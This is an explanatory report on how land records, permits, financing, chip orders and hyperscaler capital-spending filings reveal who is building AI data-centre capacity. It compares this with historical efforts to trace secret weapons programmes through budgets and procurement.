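# What capital spending, chip purchases and financial filings reveal about who is building AI computing capacity

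## The records a large AI data centre leaves behind

Developers train and run frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. The non-profit research institute Epoch AI had 96 of these sites in its public database in late 2026. The largest, an Amazon campus in Indiana that serves the AI company Anthropic, could supply 1,037 megawatts (MW) to its computers alone, about the demand of a mid-sized city.

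The developer of a large AI data centre needs land, electricity, permits, loans and chips, and each of these involves another party (a county, a utility, a state agency, a bank, a supplier) that keeps its own record of the deal. Arms-control analysts call an observable trace of an activity a *signature*, and the signatures that matter here are financial and administrative. Since 2023 analysts have used them to work out who is building AI computing capacity, because the companies disclose it only in part. For each record, they ask how much capacity it implies, who is behind that capacity, and how long before the chips start work the record appears.

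### Why the capacity sits in one place

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers while it processes an enormous amount of data. No single chip could finish in a useful time, so developers split the job among many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The chips are packed closely together because fast exchange needs short connections. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack, about the size of a tall cabinet, holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Removing the heat this produces requires liquid cooling and a lot of outdoor machinery.

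Developers could spread one training run over several sites. Linking distant sites adds points of failure, but it lets a developer use spare power wherever it is available. In late 2025, Epoch's best guess was that single-site training would stay the norm for two more years, though it was far from sure. A run spread over ten modest sites would be harder to trace because each site would leave few records, and Epoch's researchers say they may miss many sites below 100 MW.

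Their size also makes these data centres slow to build. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) uses Epoch's data to give a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. An exception is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which reportedly finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

### One project from land to accounts

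Stargate Abilene, in Texas, is unusually well documented. It is the flagship of Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced with several partners in January 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of work in the first of the site's eight buildings to about 26 September 2025, and months below are counted from that date.

**Land.** Crusoe, a cryptocurrency miner turned data-centre developer, announced the campus in June 2024 without naming a tenant. The company holds the 900-acre site through a ground lease, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. Satellite images show land clearing from the end of May, 16 months ahead.

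**Grid connection.** A developer asks the local utility for power, and the request stays with the utility and the regional grid operator. Outsiders tend to see only the results: a new substation, or an entry in the operator's list of expected loads. The Abilene site already had a 200 MW substation in 2022, three years before any AI chip ran there. The likely reason is that the developers first planned a cryptocurrency mine, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). This earliest record was therefore a fair guide to the site's power but little help in predicting its use for AI.

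**Permits.** Crusoe applied to the Texas environmental agency in January 2025 for permission to run gas turbines on the site, according to the project tracker Cleanview. That was eight months ahead, and a month after Crusoe ordered its first ten turbines. Applications like this are often public, and analysts use the generators and cooling equipment they list to estimate a site's power.

**Financing.** About $4 billion for the buildings came in October 2024, before the permit application, and another $11.6 billion came in May 2025, after it. The bank JPMorgan lent $7.1 billion of the second amount. The loan agreements are private, but the parties chose to announce the totals.

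**Chip order and delivery.** Around the time of the second round, TechSpot reported that Oracle, a large cloud-computing company, would spend about $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for Abilene. The first racks arrived in June 2025, three months before the site started operating. The gap between a chip's sale and its first use is also usually three months in Epoch AI's models, though its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows a range of about six weeks to six months.

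Crusoe announced on 30 September 2025 that both buildings in the first phase were live. Images from that week show the second building unfinished, and Epoch estimates that it began operating in late December.

**Accounts.** Oracle publishes its June-to-August results in September. Spending on the first racks could therefore have become public in the same month the chips began work, but only as part of a company-wide total.

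| Step | Record | Who holds it | Public? | Months from first operation at Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Deed or ground lease; announcement | County, landowner, developer | Deeds usually, lease terms seldom | 15–16 before |
| Grid | Connection request; substation | Utility, grid operator | In part | About 36 before |
| Permits | Air and building permits | State and local agencies | Often, but it varies by place | 8 before |
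| Financing | Loan and partnership agreements | Lenders, investors | Only what they announce | 11 and 4 before |
| Chip order | Purchase contract | Buyer, supplier | Seldom, except as company totals | About 4 before |
| Delivery | Invoices; supplier's revenue | Buyer, supplier | As company totals | 3 before |
| First operation | Announcement; images | Developer, image vendors | Usually | 0 |
| Accounts | Quarterly and annual reports | Chip owner, market regulator | Yes, for listed companies | 0–3 after |

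These lead times are for the first building. Epoch estimates that the last two began operating around the start of November 2026, more than a year after the first and some months behind the mid-2026 target that Bisnow had reported. The same early records therefore gave far more warning of the full campus than of its first phase.

### Four roles at one address

The company names in those records differ because the land, buildings and chips at Abilene have different owners, and another company uses the chips. Lancium, a developer of power infrastructure, owns the land. A joint venture of Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and the small firm Primary Digital Infrastructure owns the buildings. Oracle took a 15-year lease on the buildings and pays for the chips inside them, as Siegler sets out. It owns the chips and rents them to OpenAI.

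The project exists because of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI holds neither the ground lease nor the building loans, and the chips are on Oracle's books. OpenAI's connection to the site became public because it chose to announce it. An analyst with only the 2024 land and financing records would have found a former crypto miner and an asset manager, but not OpenAI. A chip user that doesn't announce its role can stay unidentified for longer, and Epoch AI says the deals behind any given site in its database are often secret.

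The company expected to use a data centre can also change late, so a forecast can be right about the buildings but wrong about who will use them. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reports that Oracle and OpenAI negotiated an expansion of the campus in Abilene, Texas, but never signed the lease. It cites failed financing talks and a report that power for the new buildings was about a year away. Nvidia would be selling a better chip by then. Microsoft took the two expansion buildings instead in March 2026, so the campus now has two rival chip users and a single developer.

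### How the money enters the books

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The company deducts the cost from its profits over the years in which it expects to use the asset, and each year's deduction is called depreciation. For example, $26 billion of servers with an expected life of five years produces $5.2 billion of depreciation a year. The expected life is a judgement, and a company that revises it will report different depreciation on the same chips. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, the yearly cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

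Accounting rules treat a finance lease much like buying the asset on credit, while an operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. Current US rules put both on the balance sheet but require companies to record the payments differently, and a company that leases its buildings may report very little capex for them. Managers at Oracle, the obvious example, have said that the "vast majority" of its capex is computing equipment, and Epoch AI uses this remark in estimating how many Nvidia chips Oracle buys.

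A purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy goods or services later. Companies disclose these commitments in the notes to their accounts. They are an earlier sign than capex because the goods have not yet arrived. A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a named plant or producer. The plant need not supply the data centre linked to the agreement. Microsoft's plans for its Wisconsin campus, for example, include a 250 MW solar project meant to offset the gas power the campus uses.

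### From dollars to chips

Power figures for data centres are comparable only if they cover the same equipment. For a data centre with recent Nvidia equipment, Epoch AI estimates that the servers draw 1.53 times as much power as the chips inside them, that all the computing equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and that the whole facility, including cooling and lighting, draws about 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. The power drawn by all the computing equipment is called IT power. Most press reports put Abilene at 1.2 gigawatts (GW), which covers the whole facility. Its IT power is 824 megawatts (MW).

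Chips differ too much for a simple count to be useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips, released in 2022, that would have the same combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 can perform 1.979 quadrillion such operations a second. Abilene's chips can together perform about 2.02 billion trillion a second, which equals 1.02 million H100e. This measure of theoretical peak speed leaves out memory and networking, which strongly affect how much of the peak a real training run reaches.

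Epoch converts power into cost at a flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking ("compute") and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works. It uses the same rate for every generation of chip because the price of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time, although their computing performance per watt has changed a great deal.

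Take a project that somebody announces at $10 billion, all included:

- $10 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW = 0.263 GW, or 263 MW of IT power.
- 263 MW × 860 H100e per MW = about 226,000 H100e, or 225,000 in round numbers.

The 860 is a middling value for a mixed fleet. Epoch's chip specifications imply about 690 H100e per megawatt for the H100 itself, 754 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 1,210 for Nvidia's later GB200, and Epoch uses 945 for a typical blend of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. Both inputs could easily be off by a third, and the result moves like this:

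| Cost per GW of IT power | 573 H100e per MW | 860 H100e per MW | 1,147 H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 226,000 | 339,000 | 453,000 |
| $38 billion | 151,000 | 226,000 | 302,000 |
| $51 billion | 113,000 | 170,000 | 226,000 |

The corners of the table differ by a factor of four, but they aren't equally likely. Most other published costs are higher than Epoch's, which suggests the lower rows are more likely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, The Information reports, and a forum post, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), arrives at $40–50 billion by adding up infrastructure and hardware. Chip generation shifts the estimate the other way, by more than a third. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100e on 1,400 MW for a second Stargate site 20 km from Abilene, at the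 usual cost per gigawatt. At that ratio, the same $10 billion would buy roughly 680,000 H100e, three times the central estimate. A project's price is therefore a poor guide to its computing capacity unless the analyst also knows what year its chips will arrive.

It is just as easy to misread what the $10 billion covers. If it is the capex of a company that leases its buildings, the right divisor is $26 billion, and the answer rises to about 331,000 H100e. If it is a construction loan, the divisor is $12 billion and the answer is about 717,000.

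Abilene gives a rough check on these costs per gigawatt. Crusoe and its partners raised about $15 billion for the buildings, which at $12 billion per gigawatt suggests 1.25 GW of IT power, about 50% more than the site has. The on-site gas plant and the cost of borrowing may explain part of the excess. The number of chips in the reported order fits better. Each chip in a GB200 system counts as about 2.5 H100e, so 400,000 of them make roughly one million, almost exactly Epoch's estimate for the finished campus, though that estimate draws partly on Crusoe's own published chip numbers. But the order's reported price of $40 billion, at $26 billion per gigawatt, would buy enough computing equipment to fill 1.5 GW, nearly twice what Abilene can power. An earlier press report put a Google order for the same number of GB200 chips at about $15 billion. Oracle's figure may include other equipment or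 other sites, but TechSpot's report doesn't settle this, and Oracle's accounts give only company-wide totals.

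## Before AI: tracing secret weapons programmes through budgets and purchases

Oracle's company-wide totals do not show Abilene separately because of the way companies report. Governments have deliberately hidden weapons programmes inside larger totals in the same way. In a few cases, enough came out later to compare what money and purchases showed at the time with what existed. Four are useful here: the American atomic bomb project, Soviet military spending, Iraq's uranium enrichment before 1991, and the network through which the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold enrichment equipment.

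### The Manhattan Project

By the end of the Second World War, the United States had spent about $2.2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*. The money paid for factories and whole towns in Tennessee, Washington and New Mexico, and for university research. It was a huge sum for one project but under 1% of the roughly $300 billion the country spent on the war.

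Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, had to help get the money from Congress. Patterson's (1945) *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* names two sources, the Corps of Engineers and "Expediting Production", a fund he supervised. Both were broad headings in the War Department's appropriations (the sums Congress votes for a department). When the department needed more, he and General George Marshall told a House subcommittee, in closed session and off the record, that a secret project made the large requests necessary. Congress therefore voted on real headings and totals without seeing how the department divided them.

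Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* describes a secret $800 million appropriation that congressional leaders pushed through while only seven or eight members knew about it. After the war, Groves said the leaders told their colleagues that the money was for the war effort and should not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. But Patterson's memo from February 1945 shows that many more members knew that something was going on. The project employed 120,000 people, and constituents passed on stories of waste and expensive housing. A committee under Senator Harry Truman had tried to visit the plant in Washington State. Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for army money, was threatening to demand an investigation.

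Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough split of the costs into land, housing, roads and so on, which he expected to satisfy Engel for a while. He could do this because the split would confirm the project's scale without revealing its purpose, much as the early substation at Abilene was evidence of the site's power supply but not of its use for AI.

Secrets did leak from the Manhattan Project. Aftergood (2014) counts more than 1,500 leak investigations, and Soviet intelligence had agents inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Fuchs could pass on bomb physics because he worked on it, and Moscow could not have learned the same physics from a budget line. Aftergood also traces the "black" budgets of later secret American programmes, with their minimal notice to Congress, back to the Manhattan Project.

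### Soviet military spending

The CIA had the opposite problem with the Soviet Union. It could observe much of the Soviet armed forces, but it didn't know what they cost. Soviet economic statistics were "too few and too flawed" to use as they stood, writes Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, so the agency built its own accounts of the whole economy from handbooks, journals and newspapers. For the military it used what analysts called the building-block method:

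1. List the forces and activities for each year: troops, ships, missiles, aircraft, construction, training.
2. Put a price on each item. For a total in dollars, this is what the item would cost in the United States, at American pay rates. For a total in rubles, it is the Soviet price, or an estimate of it.
3. Multiply each quantity by its price and add up the results.
4. To find the burden on the economy, divide the ruble total by estimated Soviet national output.

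The alternative was to work backwards from Soviet financial statistics. In *The Significance of Divergent U.S.-USSR Military Expenditure*, a note for the US Air Force from the research institute RAND, Alexander, Becker and Hoehn (1979) judged that only the building-block method gave enough detail, though the statistics could in principle be used to check the largest totals.

In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet output from 6–8% to 11–13%, after better evidence showed that Soviet weapons prices were much higher than it had assumed. The revision changed the prices used in step 2, not the weapons counts from step 1. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that analysts count 1,000 new tanks and price them at 100,000 rubles each, for a total of 100 million rubles. If they then learn that the factory charges 200,000 rubles, the ruble total doubles but the tank count stays the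 same. The dollar total doesn't change either, because it never used the Soviet price. A joint subcommittee of Congress under Senator William Proxmire accepted the CIA's assurance that virtually its only error concerned how efficiently Soviet industry made weapons, not how many it made or how good they were.

The doubled spending estimate was, if anything, mildly reassuring, because it meant that the Soviet Union was paying far more than analysts had thought for the same forces. Not everyone read it that way. Critics such as William T. Lee, who published a book on the CIA's errors in 1977, thought the agency had made deeper mistakes. *Soviet defense spending* (Firth and Noren, 1998) is a history of the estimates by two people who spent part of their long CIA careers producing them. Its publisher places the estimates in the middle of the annual fight over the US defence budget.

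Even with an agreed list of forces, comparisons of military spending depend on the prices used. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put Soviet activities at about $120 billion for 1976, a third above American spending. By 1979 Alexander and colleagues put the Soviet margin at 45% in dollars but only 25% in rubles. Part of the difference comes from pricing millions of Soviet soldiers at American pay rates. Without personnel costs, the dollar margin also falls to 25%.

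Alexander and colleagues also warn that a year's spending is a flow, while military strength depends on a stock of equipment built up over many years. They thought a decade or so of cumulative spending would come closer to measuring that strength. The same warning applies to any spending figure, including a technology company's capex.

### Iraq before 1991

A uranium bomb needs enriched uranium, which contains far more of the rare isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Iraq worked secretly on two main ways of producing it. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed in a thin tube called a rotor. Electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which the Manhattan Project used in the 1940s, bends beams of uranium ions with enormous magnets. UN inspectors uncovered both programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by two of the inspectors,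 Davis and Kay, estimates that the whole effort was worth perhaps $5–10 billion over ten years and involved 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

The centrifuge programme bought goods that have few other uses. exportcontrols.info's *Key Contracts or Orders for the Al Furat Gas Centrifuge Manufacturing Facility* lists orders Iraq placed between mid-November 1988 and the end of January 1989 for precision machine tools, aluminium tubes, a machine for forming thin-walled cylinders, an electron-beam welder and maraging steel, an extremely strong steel suited to rotors. Anyone who saw the whole list would have recognised a centrifuge factory, but the orders went to different companies. Davis and Kay call the ease with which Iraq obtained controlled goods a glaring failure of export controls. Even the full list gave only a rough idea of the programme's scale. By their count, Iraq imported enough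 aluminium for 2,500 centrifuge housings and enough iron cores for 10,000 motors, while Iraq claimed to have had little success with the machines.

Before the war, Iraq's purchases had revealed that the centrifuge programme existed, but not its location or size. By 1990 reporters and the German authorities were questioning Bruno Stemmler, a German centrifuge expert who had brought Iraq classified drawings. According to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, he gave the wrong part of Baghdad as the location of the main research site because his Iraqi drivers had taken him there by a roundabout route. Inspectors found the site, Rashdiya, only after the war and understood its full importance only in 1995. *Does Iraq have the bomb?*, in the Australian newspaper Green Left, quotes a 1990 American intelligence view that Iraq might have one rotor spinning on a test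 bench but was not manufacturing centrifuges.

EMIS went unnoticed altogether, although the largest plant, Tarmiya, depended heavily on imports. The usual explanation, that Iraq made the equipment at home, is partly right, since it set up a string of factories for the components. But exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement* reports that by 1991 European companies had supplied 3,600 tonnes of iron for Tarmiya's magnets, against about 2,000 tonnes that Iraq had cast itself. Nearly all the copper conductor came from one Finnish firm. Iraq also left a bank record in New York when it paid for six American power supplies, in a contract of about $1 million, with a letter of credit from a Baghdad bank to the Irving Trust Company.

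Nobody recognised the pattern, more because of the goods than because of secrecy about the payments. Iron, copper and vacuum pumps have many ordinary uses, and the ones Iraq bought were not on export control lists. Iraq ordered its magnet pieces in rough form and did the final machining at home. It also split its orders. One European foundry received an order for six pieces from an Iraqi state company and, at about the same time, an order from another European company that included six more to identical specifications. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies, but so few firms make them that a bulk order would have stood out. Iraq instead bought about 40 from seven firms, copied several of the designs and imported the parts.

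A Yugoslav state company constructed Tarmiya's buildings under a contract worth over $100 million. Iraq told the company that they were workshops for heavy military equipment, and the company's staff could not enter a building after handing it over.

Western experts had also written EMIS off as obsolete, which Davis and Kay count among the major intelligence errors before the war. They leave open whether the sheer quantities should have raised questions anyway. Gsponer (2001) writes that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq would choose EMIS, and he doubts that he was the only one who knew before the war. If he is right, he did not base his conclusion on the purchases, which began in 1982.

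Iraq also rejected a third enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, partly because its officials thought that buying the supplies would attract attention. This makes the record harder to learn from, because builders tend to avoid purchases they expect analysts to watch.

An air strike, a defector and inspectors eventually exposed Iraq's EMIS programme. After the stray strike on Tarmiya, reconnaissance showed hundreds of Iraqis hurrying equipment out of the building. In 1991 a defector described a huge EMIS project, and in June inspectors photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying mostly equipment from Tarmiya.

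### The Khan network and the BBC China

Khan had access to centrifuge designs through Pakistan's own weapons programme and sold them, along with parts, to other states. In an early sale, around 1995, Iran paid him and his partner about $3 million. The cash arrived in suitcases at a guesthouse in Dubai, according to The Washington Times (2004), so a search of bank transfers would have found little trace of it. The network also traded in ordinary oil-drilling and water-treatment equipment as cover.

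In its *Case Study* of Libya (2005), the US commission that reviewed intelligence on weapons of mass destruction credits agents inside the network. By 2000 American intelligence knew that centrifuge shipments were on their way to Libya. According to a press report summarised in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, the CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory that made the parts. In August 2003 it watched workers load five containers there and followed the shipment to Dubai, where somebody relabelled the cargo "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned ship, the BBC China.

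The United States obtained German and Italian consent to divert the ship to Taranto. In early October 2003 the authorities there removed thousands of centrifuge parts, which the cargo manifest listed as "used machine parts", according to Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*. Inspectors relying on the paperwork alone would have let the cargo through. The paperwork was useful only because the CIA already knew what was in the boxes, and tracking the ship then gave governments a place to stop it. Financial records may also have helped, since Tobey quotes the CIA's director, George Tenet, listing the network's finances among the things the agency had pieced together, but the details remain classified.

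After Libya renounced its weapons programmes that December, inspectors could compare the intelligence with the facts. The commission found that analysts had been largely right about what Libya had bought but had overestimated what it could do with those purchases. They had moved the earliest date for a Libyan bomb from 2015 to 2007, which the inspections showed was unrealistic. The commission thought this was partly because so much of the intelligence concerned purchases. An analyst who counts AI chips could make the same mistake, because delivered chips still need power, buildings and skilled engineers.

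### A pattern to test on AI

Judging by these cases, foreign purchases give a secret programme away when the goods have few makers and few other uses, and somebody is watching the sellers. Libya's shipment met all of these conditions. The iron for Iraq's magnets met none of them, and buying it abroad didn't expose the programme. Iraq's centrifuge orders were distinctive enough, but hardly anybody was watching until it was nearly too late. Home production helped Iraq mostly by shrinking the orders that would have looked suspicious, such as those for power supplies.

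AI chips only partly meet these conditions. Very few companies make the most capable ones, but the chips have an enormous lawful market, which centrifuge parts never had. Smugglers already use that market as cover. Electrical transformers, steel and cooling equipment look more like Iraq's iron. If the pattern holds, a state that must import its chips should be easier to catch than one that makes its own, and the best evidence should come from chip sellers and their employees.

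Budgets look less promising, because a government could truthfully state its total spending on computing, as some do for their armed forces in the UN's annual report on military spending, without outsiders being able to tell how many chips it had bought. Converting $10 billion into a number of chips gave a fourfold range even with American market prices. Analysts would have to estimate the price of chips that a state makes for itself, as the CIA did with Soviet tanks.

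## From 2023: reading the hyperscalers' capital spending

The companies that build most of America's AI data centres publish their spending every three months. The five largest are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle, and analysts call them *hyperscalers*. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, their capital spending was the natural place to look for an AI build-up, but the totals showed almost no sign of one for about a year.

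### A flat total in 2023

Microsoft, then OpenAI's main partner, moved first, raising its capex 45% in 2023, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The review's later growth rates imply a rise of about $13 billion, to about $41 billion. Amazon spent about $11 billion less on property and equipment than in 2022, and Meta about $4 billion less. Alphabet's spending rose by less than $1 billion, and Oracle's stayed at about $7 billion. The five companies' combined spending was therefore almost unchanged.

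Over nearly the same period, Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled, from $15 billion in the financial year ending January 2023 to $47.5 billion the following year. Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips in 2023–2025. If they also bought half in the earlier year, their Nvidia purchases grew by about $16 billion while their total capex barely changed, at about $160 billion.

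That was possible because they were spending less on other things. Amazon was cutting back on warehouses as well as data centres, Google had been skipping its usual replacement of older servers, and Meta had slowed construction while it redirected its plans towards AI. A tenth of the combined budget could therefore move to AI hardware without changing the total, which made Nvidia's sales a better record of AI spending that year than the companies' capital spending.

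The totals caught up in 2024, when Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $251 billion, and they reached $416 billion in 2025. Platformonomics points out that even Google, which had data centres worldwide and had declared an internal "Code Red" over ChatGPT, took more than a year to speed up its building noticeably.

### One series from five sets of accounts

Adding the five companies' capex together is harder than it sounds, because each defines the word differently when it reports to investors. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* avoids the companies' own totals and goes back to their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Companies must attach standard machine-readable tags to the figures in those filings, so a program can pull out the same item from each. The method has four steps:

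1. Take the cash that the company paid for property, plant and equipment in the quarter.
2. Add the value of the assets it obtained, in effect on credit, under new finance leases.
3. Match the quarters to the calendar. Oracle's September-to-November quarter, for example, counts as the fourth quarter of the year. Where a filing gives only the year so far, subtract the previous filing's figure.
4. Add up the five companies and fit a straight line through the logarithms of the quarterly totals, which amounts to assuming a constant percentage growth rate.

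Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' capital spending grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. At that rate, spending doubles about every 15 months. Epoch puts the 2025 total at nearly $500 billion, and if the trend continues, the five will spend $770 billion in 2026. Adding the roughly $35 billion that Oracle spent in the four quarters to November 2025 to Platformonomics' count of $416 billion gives a similar total of $451 billion, which 70% growth would raise to $767 billion.

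Epoch's series has gaps that lower its totals. Meta and Oracle don't use the exact tag for new finance leases, so Epoch estimates those from changes in their balance sheets and may miss some. The series also leaves out operating leases, under which Amazon alone took on $19.9 billion of assets in 2025, up from $14.1 billion in 2023, according to a copy of its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. It also excludes joint ventures that build on a company's behalf, such as Meta's in Louisiana.

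When Epoch published the trend in early 2026, it noted that company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, the quarterly scoreboard on the same Platformonomics site, adds up the companies' spending forecasts, known as *guidance*. In January the four biggest spenders' guidance for 2026 totaled a little over $640 billion, and by October it had risen to $720–740 billion. Adding Oracle, even at its 2025 level of spending, would bring the total to $755–775 billion, in line with Epoch's trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had already found in June that spending was on track.

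Higher prices account for some of that increase. Amazon raised its spending forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave the cost of memory chips as the main reason (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). At $38 billion per gigawatt, the extra $20 billion would convert to more than half a gigawatt of new data centres, but most of that capacity probably doesn't exist.

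The spending has also outgrown the cash the companies generate. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five companies' cash capex would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, and for the four biggest combined, it did. Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, reports a combined shortfall of about $45 billion at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, and a surplus of $18.6 billion at Microsoft. Companies with a shortfall have to borrow or find partners.

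### Several answers for one quarter

Several people counted the same spending for the third quarter of 2026 within weeks of each other, which makes that quarter a good test of how much the definitions matter.

| Company | Lowest count | Highest count | What probably accounts for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $39.4 billion | $45.2 billion | New finance leases; equipment received but not yet paid for |
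| Amazon | $75.8 billion | $78.7 billion | Finance leases; sale proceeds and incentives |
| Meta | $33.9 billion | $34.9 billion | Repayments on finance leases |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $51.4 billion | None: cash purchases only |

The lower figures for Microsoft and Meta come from *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article on the German investor site AktienCheck. The higher figures for Amazon and Meta come from Fitzgerald, and the lowest Amazon figure comes from Finance.ua.

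Suppose a company receives $10 billion of servers under a five-year finance lease. Microsoft would count the whole $10 billion in the quarter when the lease starts, and so would Epoch. Meta would count only its repayments, about $500 million a quarter. Alphabet and Oracle would count nothing, because their headline figures cover only cash purchases. If the company instead bought the servers outright, received them in September and paid in November, Microsoft would count them in the third quarter and everyone else in the fourth.

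Microsoft's two figures, $45.2 billion and $39.4 billion, differ because the smaller one counts only cash purchases and leaves out finance leases. Freedom Bunker's blog post *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) says cash purchases grew 103% over the year, while the total, which Microsoft itself announced, grew only 30%. Both growth rates can be right. Cash purchases a year earlier must have been about $19.4 billion out of a total of $34.9 billion, so leases and unpaid deliveries fell from $15.5 billion to $5.8 billion. Microsoft attributes the change to the timing of payments and a smaller share of finance leases, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Anyone who read only the cash figure would conclude that Microsoft had doubled its building, but much of the increase came from changes in how it paid.

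Amazon's gap is smaller but has more parts. When Amazon (2026) calculates free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, it deducts what it receives from equipment sales and incentives from its purchases. This probably produces the $75.8 billion. The $77.3 billion in the AktienCheck article would be the same purchases before that deduction. Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion includes finance leases. If this reading is right, sales and incentives come to about $1.5 billion and new leases to about $1.4 billion.

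Across the four companies, the totals range from about $203 billion to $210 billion, depending on the definition of capital spending. That gap of under 4% is small compared with the other uncertainties in estimating chip numbers from spending. For one company over one year, however, the choice of definition can turn a 30% rise into a doubling. Microsoft's broad definition is the best guide to what physically arrived, because it includes equipment that the company hasn't paid for yet. Amazon also had more than $10 billion of such equipment at the end of 2025, according to Platformonomics.

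### How much of it is AI

None of the five publishes a figure for AI capex. Managers tell investors on calls that AI is driving the growth but, as Epoch notes, they don't give the exact portion, so outsiders have to estimate it from whatever breakdown each company offers.

Alphabet said the "vast majority" of its $51.4 billion in capital spending in the third quarter went into technical infrastructure, with about 65% of that going to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. The servers and networking therefore cost at most $33 billion. At $26 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment, that would fill about 1.3 GW, but AI's share is smaller because the same budget covers Search, YouTube and ordinary cloud customers. The 65% share is still close to that of an AI build, since computing equipment makes up 68% of the cost in Epoch's model of an AI data centre. Ordinary servers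 cost much less per megawatt, so a company building mainly for them would normally have a lower share.

Microsoft reports the share of its capex that goes on short-lived assets, mostly chips. It was half in the third quarter of 2025, about two thirds in the next three quarters, and about 75% in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the rise probably comes from Microsoft filling its buildings with AI chips, but its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the 75% also included the higher cost of memory and storage (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). The fall in finance leases would also have raised the share if those leases were mainly for buildings.

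Amazon's total needs the most correction because it also covers warehouses, robots and satellites. The correction is easier because Amazon publishes separate figures for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS accounted for $96.5 billion of Amazon's $134.7 billion in spending in 2025, so counting the whole sum as data-centre spending gives a figure almost $40 billion too high. For the third quarter of 2026, Fitzgerald gives AWS $51.1 billion and calls this over 73% of the total, but by his own figures it is 65%. Even the AWS figure is only an upper limit on AI spending, because AWS still builds for ordinary computing too.

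Epoch estimated the share of Microsoft's and Meta's capex that went to Nvidia. It multiplied Nvidia's data-centre revenue by the share analysts attribute to each company (about 21% for Microsoft and about 11% for Meta), then divided by that company's capex. The method suits these two companies best because they rely mainly on Nvidia for AI computing. The ratio climbs quickly through 2023 and reaches 30% in 2024, so counting chips separately shows the shift that was missing from the totals.

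That 30% covers only the two companies' purchases from Nvidia. If their buildings and power equipment cost what Epoch assumes for a typical site, all AI spending would account for about 44% of their capex in 2024. The figure would be lower for a company that rents its buildings, and higher for one that also buys AI chips from other makers.

The test has a circular step. Assuming Meta's share of Nvidia's sales stayed at 11%, Nvidia's part of Meta's capex would have fallen in 2025, in the middle of an AI boom. Epoch found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. The correction was sensible, but it means the 2025 ratio is no longer independent evidence that Meta was spending more of its budget on AI.

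Capex is a less reliable guide to Nvidia purchases for Google, which designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Epoch estimates that Google spent about $12–13 billion on TPU chips in 2025, and it probably spent several times that on the data centres around them. Together, that would be more than the roughly $18 billion by which Google's capex exceeded Meta's. Google could therefore outspend Meta overall and still buy less from Nvidia, as analysts think it does, but the capex figures can't show how much less.

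More recent figures allow a rough check on all of them together. Nvidia had $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in its quarter to October 2026, and about $60.1 billion of that came from hyperscalers, according to the AktienCheck article. That is 29% of what the four biggest spent in the third quarter, and slightly less with Oracle included. Amazon and Google also fill data centres with their own chips, so the AI share of the five companies' spending must be well above that.

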